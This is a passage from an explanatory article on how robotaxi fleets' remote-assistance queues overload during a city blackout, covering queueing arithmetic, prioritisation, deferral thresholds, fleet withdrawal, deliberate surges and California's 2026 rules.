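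Stopped cars can also cause new requests. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and a blocked car may request a route around the one in front. If each request leads to half a new request on average, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original number. If each leads to one new request on average, the total keeps growing until the cars run out of room or the company withdraws them.

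### Why the average misleads

Seventy agents would usually be enough for an average of 50 requests a minute if the cars sent requests independently of each other. The number would usually stay within about 15 of the average and would practically never reach 140. But a blackout makes every car in the area uncertain at the same time. This is a common-cause failure, even though the cars' sensors can all be working correctly.

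Even a large surge barely changes average demand. If the blackout in the example lasted six hours and happened once a year, it would raise the average by only about 0.25%. Waymo says in its letter that it bases staffing on projections by city, time of day, and expected trips and mileage. Those projections could be accurate on every normal day without showing how many agents a blackout requires.

Better software can lengthen waits in an emergency if it leads a company to cut staff. Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile and says that staffing "will change accordingly". If the normal request rate halves and Waymo halves its staff from 70 to 35, the agents will be no busier on an ordinary day. But if a blackout still makes 1,000 cars ask after every five minutes of driving, the wait will be about 13 minutes instead of about 4. Before cutting staff, Waymo should check whether requests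 have also become rarer in emergencies.

The most direct remedy is to hire enough agents for the surge. In the example, this would take about 110 agents, of whom about 85 would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the same thing happened to all 3,000 cars at once, the company would need about 270. A company could train other employees to help in emergencies, but they would have little practice at a job where mistakes can be dangerous. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Insurance Journal that the US government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

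### Asking fewer questions

Waymo is sending its cars details of regional power outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

Information about an outage can remove a lot of doubt. Suppose that on a normal day 1 traffic light in 10,000 is dark, and that a car's cameras fail to detect the light of 1 working signal in 1,000, perhaps because of glare. If the car detects no light, the probability that the signal is really dark is only about 9%. If the car has been told that 90% of the signals in the area are dark, the probability given the same image is 99.99%. The car then has almost no reason to ask about the signal, although it still has to judge whether the junction is clear.

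But a wrong report misleads the whole fleet. If the power comes back and the cars still have the old outage report, a car that fails to detect a red light because of glare will calculate that the signal is almost certainly dark. So the report needs an expiry time, and a car that detects a working signal should report it so that the company can check whether power has returned.

An agent's answer can also serve several cars. Suppose the 1,000 cars are driving among 200 dark junctions. If an agent confirms the state of each signal every five minutes and the company shares the answer with all the cars, the blackout causes 40 requests a minute instead of about 200. Requests from other cities bring the total to 73 a minute, about half of what the agents can handle. A second agent would even have time to check each signal independently, which would bring the total to 113.

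Without that second check, one wrong answer would affect about five cars. The agent should also confirm only facts that stay the same from car to car. A signal can stay dark for five minutes, but a crossing that is safe for one car may be unsafe by the time the next arrives.

### Deciding whose question comes first

If the queue is unavoidable, the company can at least put the dangerous cases first. A car standing on tram tracks or in front of a fire station should get an answer before one parked at the kerb. If 10% of requests in the example are urgent and go to the front, they get a reply in about half a minute. The others wait only slightly longer, about 4.6 minutes instead of 4.2.

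But the ranking relies on what the cars report. A car that hasn't detected the ambulance behind it will rank its own request too low. Dispatchers can correct this by calling, but only if somebody answers.

The order also matters when cars block each other. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the last one first achieves nothing. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. A company that knows where all its cars are could treat the line as one problem and give it to one agent.

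Answering requests strictly in order of arrival can waste the agents' time. If a description of the traffic is useful for only one minute and every request waits four, the agents will spend all their time on answers that arrive too late. The software should cancel a request when the car has resolved the problem without help, and show the agent the current scene instead of the one from four minutes earlier.

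A workload limit reduces the number of requests that enter the queue. Learning to defer, which hands over the cases a person is likely to judge better than the machine, can include such a limit in two ways. The first is to fix the number of questions and select the most useful ones. In the example, the company could accept 112 requests a minute to keep the agents 80% busy. Of these, 33 come from other cities, which leaves room for 79 of the 200 from the blackout. The cars would have to handle about 60% of the blackout cases without help.

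The second way is to assign more harm to asking as the queue grows. Suppose a wrong crossing does 1,000 units of harm, each minute of blocking a street does 1, and the agent is always right. With a half-minute wait, a car should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 0.05%. With a wait of 4.2 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.42%. It should be higher still if the designer counts the delay that each question causes for other cars.

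Either method makes the cars more likely to act alone on a day when the streets are unusually confusing, for example because drivers are ignoring the four-way stop rule or police officers are directing traffic by hand. A workload limit should therefore not allow a car to go just because no agent is free. If the car is too unsure to cross safely, it needs another fallback.

### When to give up waiting

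A time limit prevents a car from waiting indefinitely. If the cars in the example stop waiting after one minute, about 30% of the requests go unanswered. What each car does next matters more than the exact limit. At a quiet dark junction, it may be reasonable for the car to cross as it would at any four-way stop. Next to a loading school bus, the car should stay where it is.

Staying put does more harm when many cars do it. One stopped taxi is usually an inconvenience, but several hundred can block ambulances. A car can't tell from its own sensors how many others have stopped. The company can tell, and it could instruct its cars to leave the traffic lanes once the number reaches a limit.

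Smith has argued for four years that SAE International should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't may belong in level 3 of SAE's scale, where the automation relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it doesn't.

Withdrawing cars early removes the cause of the queue. In the example, the agents could keep up if about 410 of the 1,000 cars in the blackout left the road. Zoox told the senator in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. It can also bring in more staff or move requests to another centre.

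At the assumed request rates, more than 300 cars would be waiting within ten minutes, so there is little time to decide. A car leaving the area may have to cross several dark junctions and could ask for help at each one. It is therefore better to park some cars nearby first, as Waymo eventually did before returning them to its depots in waves.

Early withdrawal also leaves people without transport when they may need it most. One resident told Fortune that he was taking an Uber to the airport because the outage had closed his train station. If a company withdraws its cars at every small power cut, it will often do so unnecessarily. A sensible trigger might be a growing queue together with a confirmed outage, since a long queue alone could come from a brief software fault.

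### A surge that somebody causes

An attacker could create the same backlog without cutting the power. In the example, the agents can handle 90 more requests a minute than they receive on a normal day. An attacker who triggered more than 90 extra requests a minute, for example with false satellite signals or decoy cones on busy roads, would delay answers for the whole fleet. In 2023, activists in California stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, one car at a time.

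A company can limit the damage by reserving some agents for each region. If 20 of the 70 agents serve only the 2,000 cars outside the blackout, those cars get answers in just over half a minute, while the wait inside the blackout rises from 4.2 minutes to 5. Reserving agents keeps an attack or accident in one city from slowing answers in others, but it wastes capacity if the reserved agents are idle.

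Ranking requests by danger also lets an attacker send a fake emergency to the front of the queue. The company could check whether several cars report the same hazard, but a physical decoy can make them all report a hazard that isn't there.

### What the rules require

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, four months after the blackout, although work on them had begun in 2024. The section on remote assistants in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents must be available, but sets no minimum number. The company's safety case, the argument and evidence that its vehicles are safe enough, must also describe its response times and its average and maximum latency. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the rules on remote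 assistants to commercial services.

The rules do set deadlines for dealing with emergency services, which took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A vehicle asks a remote assistant for help | The company describes its response times, but there is no fixed limit |
| An emergency official calls the company | Staff who know the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds |
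| An emergency official uses the vehicle's voice link | The official reaches such staff within 30 seconds |
| An emergency official orders vehicles out of an area | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |

The 30-second limit on answering the phone would have ruled out the 53-minute hold in December. But neither that limit nor the two-minute limit on the company's instruction covers how long the vehicles take to leave. A car waiting for help at a dark junction may be unable to follow the instruction.

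Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", including whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time. The definition covers only vehicles that someone has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer and drives on doesn't count. So most of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout probably wouldn't appear in these reports, even though they are the best evidence of a backlog.

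The DMV can now also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours of operation. Under the previous rules, it could only suspend or revoke the permit. A smaller fleet means fewer requests in an emergency, so this power could limit the risk until a company shows that it has enough help available.

The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator has announced a bill that would set standards for the agents' location and qualifications, connection latency, and reporting. Lower latency would barely shorten a wait of several minutes.

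A fixed staffing ratio would be easy to check but could be badly wrong. Waymo's figures amount to one agent for every 43 cars, which in the example is plenty on a normal day but far too few in the blackout. A more useful rule would limit how long cars wait in a specified emergency, such as the failure of every traffic light in a city during the evening rush. Koopman and Cummings want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Koopman also suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. A company could run part of such a drill without cars by sending its agents recorded requests at the rate expected in a blackout and measuring how quickly and accurately they reply.
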